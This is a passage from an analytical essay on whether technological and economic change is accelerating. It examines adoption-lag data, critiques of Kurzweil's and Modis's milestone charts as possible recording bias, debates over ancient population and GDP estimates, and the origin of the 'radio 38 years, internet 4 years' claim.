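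In a much earlier version of their paper, which covered 19 technologies in 21 industrialized countries, Comin and Hobijn (2006) looked for what shortened adoption lags. Better-educated countries adopted computers, robots and electricity sooner, and countries more open to trade were quicker to adopt new aircraft and ships. Whether a country was democratic made little difference. Education and trade have grown enormously since 1800, so they could explain a speed-up that began before the computer.

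Income and adoption are hard to separate, because richer people may buy more new machines, which in turn raise incomes. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *Technology Diffusion and Postwar Growth*, found that the countries that caught up most with the United States after 1945 were also those where adoption of new technologies sped up.

Falling prices help any product spread, but prices have fallen much faster for some products than for others. The cheapest IBM personal computer cost 210 hours of work in 1981, according to HumanProgress' *Cost and Adoption of New Technologies*, while a tablet with a keyboard cost 5.6 hours in 2018. Cox and Alm report that a mobile phone cost as much as $3,500 in 1984, and that by the time they wrote, phone companies often gave one away with a contract.

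Much of this speedup came from the microchip. Inventors built the first video recorders and microwave ovens in the early 1950s, but fewer than 1% of American homes had either in 1971, when the first microprocessor appeared. By 1986 a quarter had both. Cheap chips do much less to lower the price of products whose main cost is pipes, steel or labour.

Other causes of faster adoption help only products that can use something people already have. Telephone companies had to run a wire to every home, and the last homes were often the most expensive to reach. Most families who went online in the 1990s used those wires, and many used a computer they had bought for other reasons. Smartphones could use mobile networks that already covered most of the country.

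Older products also had this advantage. The Geography of Transport Systems attributes radio's rapid spread partly to not needing wires to each home, and notes that manufacturers such as RCA bought radio stations so that buyers would have something to listen to. Electricity reached 90% of American homes in 1949, just before television took off. A family in 1950 could plug in a television and receive broadcasts immediately, much as a family today can start using generative AI on a phone it already owns.

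The slow spread of the dishwasher suggests that higher incomes and faster news are not enough to make a technology spread quickly. The dishwasher reached a tenth of American homes only in 1963, late enough to benefit from both, but took until 1996 to reach half. Those 33 years are about as long as the telephone took. The video recorder went from 10% to 50% in two years, between 1985 and 1987. In the 1980s, Americans' incomes and access to news were the same for both products. But a dishwasher needs plumbing and kitchen space, and many people were content to wash dishes by hand, while a video recorder plugs into a television, which nearly every home already had.

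## The case that acceleration is a matter of perspective

The trend in the Dallas table depends on the choice of its eleven products. Kurzweil's other well-known chart depends far more on choice, because it shows the most important events in the history of life and technology. The gaps between these events shrink from billions of years to little more than a decade. Some critics think the chart would look much the same even if nothing had sped up, because people remember the recent past in more detail and divide it more finely.

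### Kurzweil's milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) plots how many years ago each event happened against the number of years until the next one, using logarithmic scales for both. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, which he reads as continual acceleration.

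He expected people to object that he had picked events to suit his argument, so he also plotted fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points form a thicker band along the same line. The physicist Theodore Modis had already merged most of these lists into 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, and these milestones also follow the line.

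The choice of events still matters. Kurzweil's own selection puts printing and the experimental method in a single point, although about 150 years separate Gutenberg's press from Galileo's experiments. It also combines complex cells and multicellular life, which Modis's list places more than a billion years apart. Yet the computer and the personal computer get a point each, only about thirty years apart. Splitting the old points and merging the recent ones would show less acceleration.

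### How forgetting can look like acceleration

Schmidhuber made his own list of events, counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, farming began 128 lifetimes before, and the industrial revolution about 4. Each interval in the full list is half as long as the previous one, and he puts the error in the dates at not much more than 10%. But he warns readers to be skeptical of it, because he was born in 1963 and would like to see history converge while he is alive, so he may have noticed the events that fit and ignored the rest.

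He also imagines a historian in 1525. Printing reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the sequence would converge in 1540.

Schmidhuber suggests that memories and history books may give equal space to periods that double in length as they go further back. The period from two to four lifetimes ago, for example, would get as much space as the period from four to eight. He doesn't measure how history books divide their pages, but the rule is precise enough for us to work out what it implies.

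Suppose important events happen at a constant rate, and the chance that an event gets onto a list is proportional to 1/a, where a is its age in years. The list then contains c/a events per year, for some constant c. Starting from one listed event, the average wait until the next is:

gap = a / (1 + c)

The 1 is there because listed events become denser as the present approaches. Taking logarithms gives:

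log(gap) = log(a) − log(1 + c)

This appears as a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. The gap between events reaches zero when their age does, so the line always converges on the time when the list was compiled.

For example, suppose one important event happens every year, and an event from *a* years ago has a 1.3/*a* chance of making the list.

| Years before the list | Events that happened | Events on the list | Average spacing on the list |
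|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 90 | 3 | 30 years |
| 100 to 1,000 | 900 | 3 | 300 years |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 3 | 3,000 years |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 90,000 | 3 | 30,000 years |

Nothing speeds up in this imaginary history, but the list seems to show events becoming a thousand times as frequent. The average gap after an event is 43% of the event's age, compared with about half in Modis's list.

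The explanation is worth taking seriously partly because the same line fits the formation of stars, the evolution of mammals and the sale of computers, which have very different causes. Modis himself finds this remarkable. It is less surprising if the pattern comes from the observer, who is the same in every case.

But recency can't explain every such list. Korotayev (2024) finds in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* that development in the universe slowed over its first few billion years. If people listed fewer events the further back they looked, that period should show acceleration too.

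### Would the chart have pointed to 1800?

The writer Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his blog, that the chart would have pointed to "now" in almost any year. His example is Benjamin Franklin drawing it in 1800 and concluding that the singularity had arrived. (Franklin had been dead for ten years, but the point stands.)

Kelly's reasoning is a little loose, because he treats the line as exponential growth. A straight line on a chart with two logarithmic scales means hyperbolic growth, which does have a special date. If milestones were converging on 2029, for example, the gaps between them in 1800 would still have been about 110 years long, and Franklin's line should have levelled off.

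But he could hardly have seen it. If Modis's list is cut off at 1800, its last gap is the 316 years between the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution. That gap is 59% of the Renaissance's age in 2000 and 93% of its age in 1800, a tiny difference on a chart that runs from decades to billions of years. A gap between two past events also can't be longer than the time since the first, so no point can rise far above the line.

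Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, repeated that nobody should extend this chart into the future, and said its only point was to show that major changes had come faster and faster. That answers Kelly's objection to the forecast, but not Schmidhuber's objection about whether the changes came faster at all.

### Fifteen lists from one century

Kurzweil's defence is that fifteen lists agree. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, an unfriendly review of Kurzweil's book, explains where the lists came from. Modis had collected the data himself and had little success finding independent sources. One list, from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, had no dates until Modis added them, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. Modis thought the other twelve lists had heavily influenced both. One of the sources was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted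 online. Kurzweil then counted Modis's average of thirteen lists as another list.

By Modis's count, only twelve of the fifteen lists were therefore independent. Twelve would still be a respectable number if the lists had different biases, but Schmidhuber points out that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporaries. Combining their lists cancels out individual quirks, such as one author's fondness for dinosaurs, but not any bias that comes from living in the late twentieth century.

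A better test would use lists compiled long ago. Old lists should converge near their own dates if the pattern comes from memory, and near ours if it comes from history. Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 is imaginary, but the American historian Henry Adams drew up a real series in 1909. He described a mechanical phase of history from 1600 to 1900, followed by an electric phase lasting the square root of 300 years, or about seventeen and a half. He predicted that the next phase would last about four years and that human thought would reach its limit in 1921.

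Adams's series ended 12 years after he wrote. In 1983 the astronomer Gerald Hawkins published a series of great changes in world view that ended 70 years later, in 2053, and Schmidhuber's 2006 series ends 34 years later, in 2040. Both modern series end more than a century after Adams's, as Kelly would expect, but the end dates don't closely follow the year of writing. Hawkins wrote 23 years before Schmidhuber, yet his series ends 13 years later. This isn't a clean test, because Adams also calculated that if the mechanical phase lasted another century, the limit would come around 2025, close to the modern dates.

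### Modis tries to measure importance

A list of milestones can't show acceleration unless the milestones are comparable. If recent ones are less important, they may be closer together only because the compiler has lowered the bar. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, tried to deal with this by assuming that his milestones were all equally important. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one:

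importance = change × years to the next milestone

If all the milestones are equally important, the change each one brings is inversely proportional to the gap before the next. That gap was 316 years for the Renaissance milestone and 45 years for the one that combines DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy. By this method, the second therefore brought seven times as much change as the first.

The only information that number uses about printing presses or transistors is their dates. If people list recent events more readily, the gaps between those events shrink, and the formula gives a higher value for "change". Modis's assumption lets him do the calculation, but he takes for granted the comparison he needed to test.

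In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) also used the series to compare forecasts from two curves. An exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022. An S-curve, which he preferred, predicted the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. A later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reported that none of the milestones due by 2018 had appeared.

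Milestones clearly did not start arriving every six days. The earlier forecast dates are a weaker test, because someone has to decide what counts as a milestone. Someone who counts the smartphone could say that the first forecast was right to within a couple of years. Modis has since chosen AI, which he dates to 2023, 14 years later than the exponential forecast and 10 years earlier than the S-curve forecast.

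His newest list in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* has 14 milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire. He asked more than 100 Nobel laureates for suggestions and added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which learned history from modern texts. The list puts the peak of complexity at about the present and the next comparable milestone around 2050. He acknowledges that choosing milestones is subjective.

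Modis, who collected Kurzweil's data, had expressed a deeper doubt in an afterthought to the 2012 paper. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list of milestones because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook or the internet was. Important events naturally fade from collective memory, he wrote, and "this by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones".

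### Korotayev's turning point

Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, takes the pattern as real but draws the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil. He turned each gap in Modis's list into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years became 0.01 milestones a year, and looked for the curve that fitted best:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here t is the year. Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, but Korotayev shows that an exponential fits very poorly and this hyperbola fits almost perfectly. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had independently compiled another list, which gave a similar curve with a singularity in 2027.

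Korotayev thinks the years around 2029 will more likely bring a turning point, after which development gradually slows down, than an explosion in technology. He compares the curve with von Foerster's population equation, which pointed to nearly the same date and failed because population growth slowed.

The curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in Modis's data, but the ages run from decades to billions of years, and over such a range even a loose relationship scores highly. A list produced by forgetting alone would typically score about 97%. Modis's method can tighten the fit further. He sorted 302 events into time bins that get longer further into the past and took one milestone from each cluster, which tends to space the milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale regardless of what happened in history.

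Recording bias would produce the same equation as Korotayev's, but with a convergence date of about 2000, when Modis compiled the list, instead of 2029. Nearly all of that 29-year difference comes from one gap, the 45 years between the transistor cluster and the internet. The other gaps fit a convergence in 2000 at least as well. A single gap is a weak basis for deciding whether the pattern reflects a turning point in world history or recording bias.

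Real acceleration could produce the same curve. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, propose that new things arise as combinations of existing ones. Five elements have 31 possible combinations and ten have 1,023, so the opportunities multiply quickly. If larger combinations are harder to achieve, the model produces the hyperbola that Korotayev found. When the model moves in separate steps, as real events do, the rate never reaches infinity.

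This account is plausible for technology, since inventors do combine older inventions, but it is hard to apply to a list that begins with the Big Bang and the origin of the Milky Way. Bellina and colleagues say they know of no specific mechanism behind these milestones. They show only that acceleration could explain the chart.

### The bend that moves with the chart

Charts of exponential growth can create a different illusion, which doesn't depend on forgetting. On a linear scale, an exponential curve looks almost flat for a long time and then seems to shoot upward near the end. Readers often mistake the bend for the moment when growth took off.

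Suppose something doubles every 20 years without end, and each chart is just tall enough to fit its last value.

| Last year on the chart | Curve rises above a tenth of the height | Curve rises above half the height |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1834 | 1880 |
| 1950 | 1884 | 1930 |
| 2000 | 1934 | 1980 |
| 2050 | 1984 | 2030 |

The growth rate is the same in every row, and the curve always passes half its final height one doubling time before the end. In the first chart, growth appears to take off in the late nineteenth century, but in the last chart the whole nineteenth century looks flat. Kelly reproduces pictures by Philip Winston that show the same curve with later and later cut-offs, and each apparent explosion falls in the flat part of the next picture.

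Kurzweil's book says that many trends are near the "knee" of their curves, but in his reply to Kelly he agrees that an exponential looks the same everywhere. He argues that the level still matters. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million was the same percentage increase, but it affected the world far more. He is right, and this may be what many people mean when they say that change is speeding up, but growth at a constant percentage rate isn't acceleration in the strict sense.

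Modis goes further and says that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve. He estimates that the apparent knee comes when growth has reached between 3% and 28% of its ceiling, so less than a hundredfold increase remains. But ceilings are very hard to estimate in advance. In 2012 he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of people, but well over half are now online.

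### People who felt it before

If the sense of acceleration comes from people's position in time, earlier generations should have felt it too, and they did. Adams wrote in his autobiography, privately printed in 1907, that at the current rate of progress every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power". Burnham predicted in his 1910 speech that his listeners' sons and grandsons would "demand and get results that would stagger us". In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching a singularity.

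The growth figures suggest that they were not all mistaken in thinking their own time was special. World output doubled more than twice as fast between 1870 and 1913 as in the fifty years before 1870, so growth really had sped up during the fifty years Burnham was talking about. His forecast was half right, because growth slipped slightly in his listeners' sons' time, then more than doubled in their grandsons' time.

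Adams estimated that the useful power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. That was far faster than in earlier centuries, but a constant doubling time means a steady growth rate. His figures therefore give more support to the claim that change was faster in the nineteenth century than before than to the claim that it was still speeding up.

Von Neumann was also right about his time, since the world economy has never grown faster than it did in the post-war boom. But people still felt that change was accelerating after the boom ended. Hawkins published his shrinking intervals in 1983 and Kurzweil his in 2005, both after world growth had slowed. They may have been thinking more of computing, which did improve very quickly, than of output. Still, people reported acceleration both when economic growth was rising and after it had fallen, so the feeling is poor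 evidence of whether growth was speeding up.

### What forgetting cannot change

Schmidhuber's argument works against evidence that depends on someone's judgment of what was important, but not against counts. If a company had 1,000 telephones in service in 1911, that number doesn't shrink as people forget 1911. The harvests, censuses and tax records behind the nineteenth-century growth figures also didn't change when later historians lost interest in them.

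The convergence dates also show that forgetting can't explain the population curve. Recording bias would have made a list compiled in 1960 converge on about 1960. Von Foerster's population equation, from that year, converged on a date 66 years later, and population stayed close to the equation for another three decades.

Counts can have some of the same problems. Whoever compiles an adoption table chooses which products to include, and may treat the computer, the mobile phone and the internet as three inventions while forgetting a product that spread quickly in the 1920s and then vanished. Few counts exist for the distant past, so researchers fill the gaps with estimates.

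## Whether estimates of ancient GDP can decide the question

Roodman and Hanson agree that the world economy grew very slowly in the farming era and grows quickly now, but they disagree about how growth changed between the first farms and the first factories. If growth accelerated continuously, the economy should have been growing much faster in 1500 than in 5000 BCE, whereas if growth jumped, the two rates should be about the same. The choice between them therefore depends on estimates for a period in which nobody measured output and few governments counted people.

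### How researchers built the long series

DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of average income per person. He took the population figures from Kremer, who had taken those since 10,000 BCE mostly from a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and three for earlier dates from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey.

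DeLong wrote that he could have used another authority just as well, because nearly all the long-run estimates are close together, but he warned that this doesn't make them correct. Roodman explains that they are close because authors copied or adjusted one another's numbers, adding information from ancient censuses and from studies of how many people a given kind of farming could feed. The published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if the estimates were independent.

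DeLong estimated ancient incomes from ancient population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, world population grew faster when people were richer, with each extra percentage point of population growth associated with about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed that the same relationship held earlier. He also published a version in which income stays constant before 1500. Both versions include an extra fourfold rise in income since 1800 to account for new kinds of goods, an adjustment he called somewhat arbitrary. A third version leaves it out.

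None of the three contains direct evidence about ancient output. Before 1500, each combines a population estimate with an assumption about income per person, and the assumptions conflict. Income per person rises from $404 in the year 1 to $494 in 1000 under DeLong's method without the allowance for new goods, but falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's estimates.

Roodman used Maddison's estimates of income per person where they existed, assumed $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and filled the gaps before 1500 by letting income rise and fall with population. He admits this gives the wrong result for the Black Death. His estimate of world income per person dips between 1300 and 1400, although historians think survivors in Europe became richer.

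DeLong has also changed his thinking on many issues, and he said it was time to update the paper when he introduced a reprint, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). DeLong (2026) later agreed with a critic that the pre-modern world "was not a flat line of misery", but he thinks the ups and downs are what a Malthusian economy looks like in practice.

Errors in the population figures, though, can distort estimates of ancient GDP far more than errors in income per person. Leaving aside the allowance for new goods, all of these estimates put world income per person before 1500 between about $330 and $570 a year, while population grew about a hundredfold between 10,000 BCE and 1500.

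Hanson changed only the oldest part of the series. He thought Deevey's figures were too speculative and replaced them with a genetic estimate of about 10,000 people two million years ago and a figure of half a million around 750,000 BCE. Roodman doubts that the new figures are better. Genetic evidence shows how many ancestors of living people were breeding at the time, which can be far below the number of people alive. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay gave the example of a tribe with better farming that wipes out its neighbours and multiplies, so that total population grows while genetic diversity collapses. The half-million figure seems to contain an arithmetic mistake, since the area and population density in its source multiply to almost ten million.

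### Where real output data begin

No official statistics fully cover output before 1900, or before 1950 in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* documentation. A few earlier governments collected enough tax data to allow a proper estimate for a single year, as in England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514. For most other places, economic historians infer output from wages and the size of towns.

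Researchers have used such methods to build continuous series that begin around 1000 for China, 1252 for England and 1276 for France. The database has figures for the year 1 for several parts of the Roman Empire, including Egypt, Spain, France and Greece, but they all come from one 2009 article. Estimates for whole regions of the world begin only in 1820.

Even the best of the early series are imprecise. *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts* warns against precise comparisons between single years in the Dutch data. For example, the data show at most that 1546 was a rather bad year and 1547 a much better one.

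The latest revision of Maddison's data improved the coverage of individual countries. It has almost 2,800 observations from before 1820, up from 158 in the original, partly because it includes yearly estimates where the original had one per half-century. GGDC counts 13 countries with new series that reach back centuries before the Industrial Revolution.

Most of the other changes concern modern times. Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, kept the 1990 price comparison between countries as the basis for historical incomes, added a 2011 comparison for years after 1990, and used a 1909 benchmark to correct the gap between Britain and the United States. They also adopted lower growth rates for China since the 1950s, which raised its estimated output before then.

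None of this supplies a new world total for the year 1. Our World in Data (2026) updated its world series in July 2026 but still relies on Maddison's 2010 database for the early centuries. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. It describes DeLong's and Maddison's series as the only serious attempts at a long-run world series. These two main sources on ancient growth share much of their population data.

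### Garfinkel's audit

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines how well anyone can know pre-modern growth rates. He reviewed Kremer's population series, several sets of archaeological and genetic data, and population estimates for China. His best-known finding is that Kremer's figures for the years between 10,000 and 400 BCE all ultimately came, as far as he could tell, from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

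He also asked whether the figures would show continuous acceleration if they were right. The table gives the doubling times that Kremer's series implies.

| Period | Population at start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 million | 15,500 years |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 million | 1,200 years |
| 1000 BCE–1 | 50 to 170 million | 570 years |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 million | 1,560 years |
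| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 million | 730 years |
| 1500–1700 | 425 to 610 million | 380 years |
| 1700–1800 | 610 to 900 million | 180 years |

Growth clearly sped up after the first period and again after 1500. In the 6,500 years between, doubling times fell, rose and then fell again.

Garfinkel's statistical test gave a similar result. He estimated the exponent B, which is positive when growth is hyperbolic, on data starting in 10,000 BCE, adding one observation at a time. B was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. When he gave more weight to observations that covered more years, B was significantly positive for most of the period, but mainly because of the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that one observation, which roughly covers the start of farming, this result disappeared.

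The cut-off date matters because a single jump in growth can look like continuous acceleration in this kind of test. If population had not grown before 1700 and had grown by a constant 2% a year afterwards, the same method would give a positive B. Kremer's estimate used data up to 1960, so it can't show whether growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution.

The archaeological data are independent of McEvedy and Jones. Researchers count the pieces of charcoal, human remains and other finds from each period, correct for the loss of older material, and treat the result as a guide to population. Most of the population curves show a huge burst of growth within a few thousand years, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming in that region. Many then flatten or fall. During the bursts, population grew about as fast as it did between the years 1 and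 1500 according to standard estimates, which suggests that growth in the later period may not have been unusually fast.

China's population also surged, doubling between 1000 and 1200 by McEvedy and Jones's figures. It more than doubled again in the eighteenth century, but Garfinkel found little sign that innovation was speeding up then. Maize and potatoes from the Americas let farmers use land that was unsuitable for rice or wheat, and he cites estimates that income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840. A population boom is therefore an unreliable sign of the broad technological progress in Kremer's mechanism.

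Garfinkel found very little empirical support for hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution and thought the best-grounded data were at least weakly in tension with it, but he did not claim to have disproved it. He read the archaeological results off published graphs without analysing the underlying data, and he thought there was about a one in three chance that these results are almost useless for this question. Overall, he concluded that people are in "a state of significant ignorance" about pre-modern growth.

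### The population of the year 1

The main sign of acceleration within the farming era is that population seems to have grown faster after the year 1 than before it. Kremer's estimates of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500 imply that the average doubling time fell from about 1,850 years to 1,135. But this comparison depends on the estimate for the year 1, since a higher figure would mean faster growth before that date and slower growth after it.

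| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Doubling time, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 43 million (75% lower) | 2,930 years | 450 years |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 1,850 years | 1,135 years |
| 226 million (33% higher) | 1,720 years | 1,645 years |
| 255 million (50% higher) | 1,670 years | 2,035 years |
| 298 million (75% higher) | 1,610 years | 2,910 years |

If the true figure was 50% higher than Kremer's, growth slowed down. An error of 36% is enough to remove the acceleration, because the two doubling times are equal at about 231 million.

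The result is so sensitive because population doubled only about 1.3 times between the years 1 and 1500. Raising the population estimate for the year 1 by half removes 0.6 of a doubling, or nearly half of the growth in that period. The same change adds 0.6 to the 5.4 doublings before the year 1, an increase of only about a tenth.

Errors of this size are plausible. A climate research database that Roodman consulted gives its population estimates a margin of error of plus or minus 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700. Maddison preferred higher figures for Asia in the year 1 than McEvedy and Jones did, which brought his world total to about 226 million. Using that total in the calculation removes almost all of the acceleration.

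The acceleration is somewhat more robust in output than in population, because Maddison's income estimates rise between the years 1 and 1500. For output calculated from Roodman's inputs, the true figure for the year 1 would have to be nearly 60% higher than the estimate for the acceleration to disappear. An error that large is still within the 75% margin, and the extra robustness depends on income estimates that are themselves uncertain.

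Roodman accounted for the margins of error by giving the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. This reduces the influence of bad numbers, but it can't correct an error that many sources have copied.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were very noisy and that this could easily invalidate any conclusion about growth rates in that period, but he disagreed about the implications. He argued that losing one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration should make people less certain and return them roughly to what they believed before they saw it.

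He also pointed out that these figures contain some of the best evidence against continuous acceleration. In Kremer's series, population grew tenfold in the 4,000 years up to 1000 BCE. If it had followed a smooth curve with Roodman's B of 0.55, it would have grown another 8.5-fold in about 1,100 years, but that took 2,500. Someone who rejects the data cannot cite this shortfall as evidence for growth modes.

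Christiano's prior beliefs favour continuous acceleration, partly because three exponentials need more parameters. Extra parameters let a model take many more forms, so each particular form starts out less likely, even if the model as a whole is as likely as the simpler one. He thinks people take three exponentials seriously mainly because of a traditional belief that farming and industry were sudden revolutions. He said that if guesses about ancient populations can't be used as evidence, then neither can this belief. Growth rose gradually after 1500, the period with the best data.

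Garfinkel replied that economic historians rely on more than estimates of world GDP when they describe the Industrial Revolution as a break, but conceded that their evidence is "also far from great". The alternative he found most likely was that growth in each era was irregular but stayed below a rough ceiling, which rose when the economy changed, rather than following three neat exponentials. He added that the population figures after 1500 are still guesses for most of the world, and that the spread of American crops gave growth a one-off boost.

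This makes Garfinkel's position harder to refute, but he also can't claim that the evidence supports it, because irregular growth under an unknown ceiling is compatible with almost any data. Christiano's preference for the simpler model is a reasonable starting point, but it is not a finding about the ancient economy.

Christiano's best argument about the data uses compound growth. Suppose output grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. The standard estimates give a rise of about 50-fold, and nobody thinks they are wrong by a factor of hundreds.

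But the result depends on where the period ends. Christiano noted that if output only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, constant growth implies a 100-fold rise before then, which is far more believable. For population, an error of 36% would remove the acceleration if the comparison ends in 1500, but the error would have to be 73% if it ends in 1700. The later date strengthens the case for acceleration, but it includes two centuries that many historians would count as part of the transition to industry. Christiano replies that anyone who believes in two revolutions must then date the second from about 1500, which makes it look much less sudden.

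### Roodman's reply

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. In much of his essay, Garfinkel tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1. Any B above zero leads to a singularity, and Roodman's estimate for output is only 0.55. Rejecting a B of 1 is therefore evidence against Kremer's version but not against continuous acceleration in general.

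Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism" and agreed that B above zero was the more important hypothesis. In his own estimate for population up to 1700, the plausible range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. As population grew from 4 million to 610 million, the growth rate would have risen about twelvefold at the top of that range and fallen by nearly two thirds at the bottom. The range excludes Kremer's B of about 1 but includes both strong acceleration and a slowdown, even before allowing for errors in the figures.

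Garfinkel and Roodman also had different aims. Garfinkel was mainly testing Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution. Only data from before the Industrial Revolution can test it, because every theory accepts that growth rose afterwards. Roodman was mainly extrapolating, so he had no reason to discard the last three centuries. This difference explains how Roodman can report a B 11 standard errors above zero while Garfinkel finds nothing significant before 1750. Roodman's estimate is precise because he assumes that one law covers the whole period, an assumption Garfinkel questions.

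Roodman had asked for clearer statistical models on all sides, but he conceded that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than a verbal debate. Garfinkel nearly agrees, and would ignore any result about the pre-modern period that depended on the exact choice of model.

### Which conclusions survive the errors

Some conclusions hold however bad the estimates are. Population can't have doubled every 500 years on average between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, because to reach 170 million by the year 1 it would have had to start at about 160 people. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so growth has accelerated greatly since ancient times.

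Average growth was also clearly slower in the hunting era than in the farming era. Deevey's figures imply that population doubled about every 200,000 years before 10,000 BCE. Even if his starting figure is ten times too high or too low, the doubling time is still more than 100,000 years, dozens of times longer than in the farming era.

Growth almost certainly sped up between 1500 and 1800 as well. Kremer's figures give a doubling time of about 280 years for that period. Raising his estimate for 1500 by half lengthens the doubling time to about 600 years, which is still shorter than the 790 years the same change gives for 1 to 1500.

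The population figures are too inaccurate to support the claim that growth was already speeding up during the farming era, or any precise value of B for that era. The same errors undermine the idea that farming economies grew at one constant rate. Hanson's doubling time of 860 or 909 years comes from the same figures and would also change with a different number for the year 1. Estimates of ancient GDP therefore can't show whether growth accelerated continuously or in a few jumps. *A note on historical economic growth* acknowledges that perfect data might show a mixture of both.

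### What evidence could separate the two accounts

If B is 0.55, an economy should have grown more than ten times as fast in 1500 CE as in 5000 BCE, whereas a single farming mode implies about the same growth rate at both dates. Estimates of each rate correct to within a factor of two would usually be enough to tell the two accounts apart, although plagues and other shocks could disturb growth for centuries at a time.

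Archaeological counts are the most promising source because they don't depend on anyone's guess about the world total, but at present they have two weaknesses. Settled farmers leave different remains from people who move around, so the number of finds can rise faster than the number of people. Christiano also suspected that researchers had dated the start of intensive farming by looking for the point where the curve turned upward, and Garfinkel couldn't rule this out. A fairer test would date the change from crops, tools or irrigation before looking at population. When Garfinkel published his essay, another researcher, Alex Lintz, was working on a more rigorous analysis of these data.

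Comparing regions that had no contact before 1500 would be another test. If larger populations produce more ideas, growth should have accelerated sooner in Eurasia than in the Americas. Roodman considered this comparison but found the American data too poor, since McEvedy and Jones give only seven estimates for the period from 10,000 BCE to 1500.

Better GDP estimates would not fully settle whether technological change has accelerated. The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out in the same discussion that an invention's effect on GDP depends on the size of the sector that uses it. Even a huge improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. Invention could therefore have sped up for centuries before the change appeared in even a perfect record of GDP.

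## Whether adoption times shrink when measured alike

Companies and census takers counted telephones, radios and televisions as they spread, so those records are far better than any estimate of ancient output. Comparisons of adoption times can still be wrong if they count different things for old and new products. The most famous example is the claim that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, television 13 and the internet 4.

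### Where the 50-million claim came from

In January 2001 the Norwegian researcher Gisle Hannemyr started collecting examples of this claim. In *The Internet as Hyperbole*, he reports finding several hundred in newspapers, advertisements, scientific papers and political speeches. Most gave no source. Others credited one of more than a dozen people, including Bill Gates, usually without a time or place. The same numbers were used for different regions, including Asia in one newsletter.

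The earliest version he found was a chart in a May 1997 Morgan Stanley report on internet retailing. On the chart, radio starts in 1922 and reaches about 50 million American users in 1960, which gives the 38 years. Television starts in 1950 and has about 45 million users by 1960.

If the chart's figures counted people, only 28% of Americans used radio in 1960 and 25% used television. Hannemyr's totals for that year are 149 million for radio and 142 million for television. He could not explain the gap, and the people who made the chart did not answer him. The chart most likely counted households. The United States had about 53 million households in 1960, and nearly nine in ten, or about 46 million, had a television.

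In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce restated the chart as how long it took before 50 million people tuned in. It also moved the internet's start from 1994 to 1993, when the first version of the Mosaic browser let non-technical people use the Web, and shortened the internet's time from five years to four. It used estimates of worldwide use to show that the internet had reached 50 million in 1997. So the famous comparison is probably between American homes with a radio and internet users worldwide.

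The numbers appeared in American media within days. A report for the European Commission copied them that October without credit. In January 1999 a supplement to the *Observer* newspaper changed them to 37 years, 15 years and just over three, and replaced the internet with the Web. A scholarly book then cited the *Observer* and presented the figures as worldwide.

### Counting users the same way

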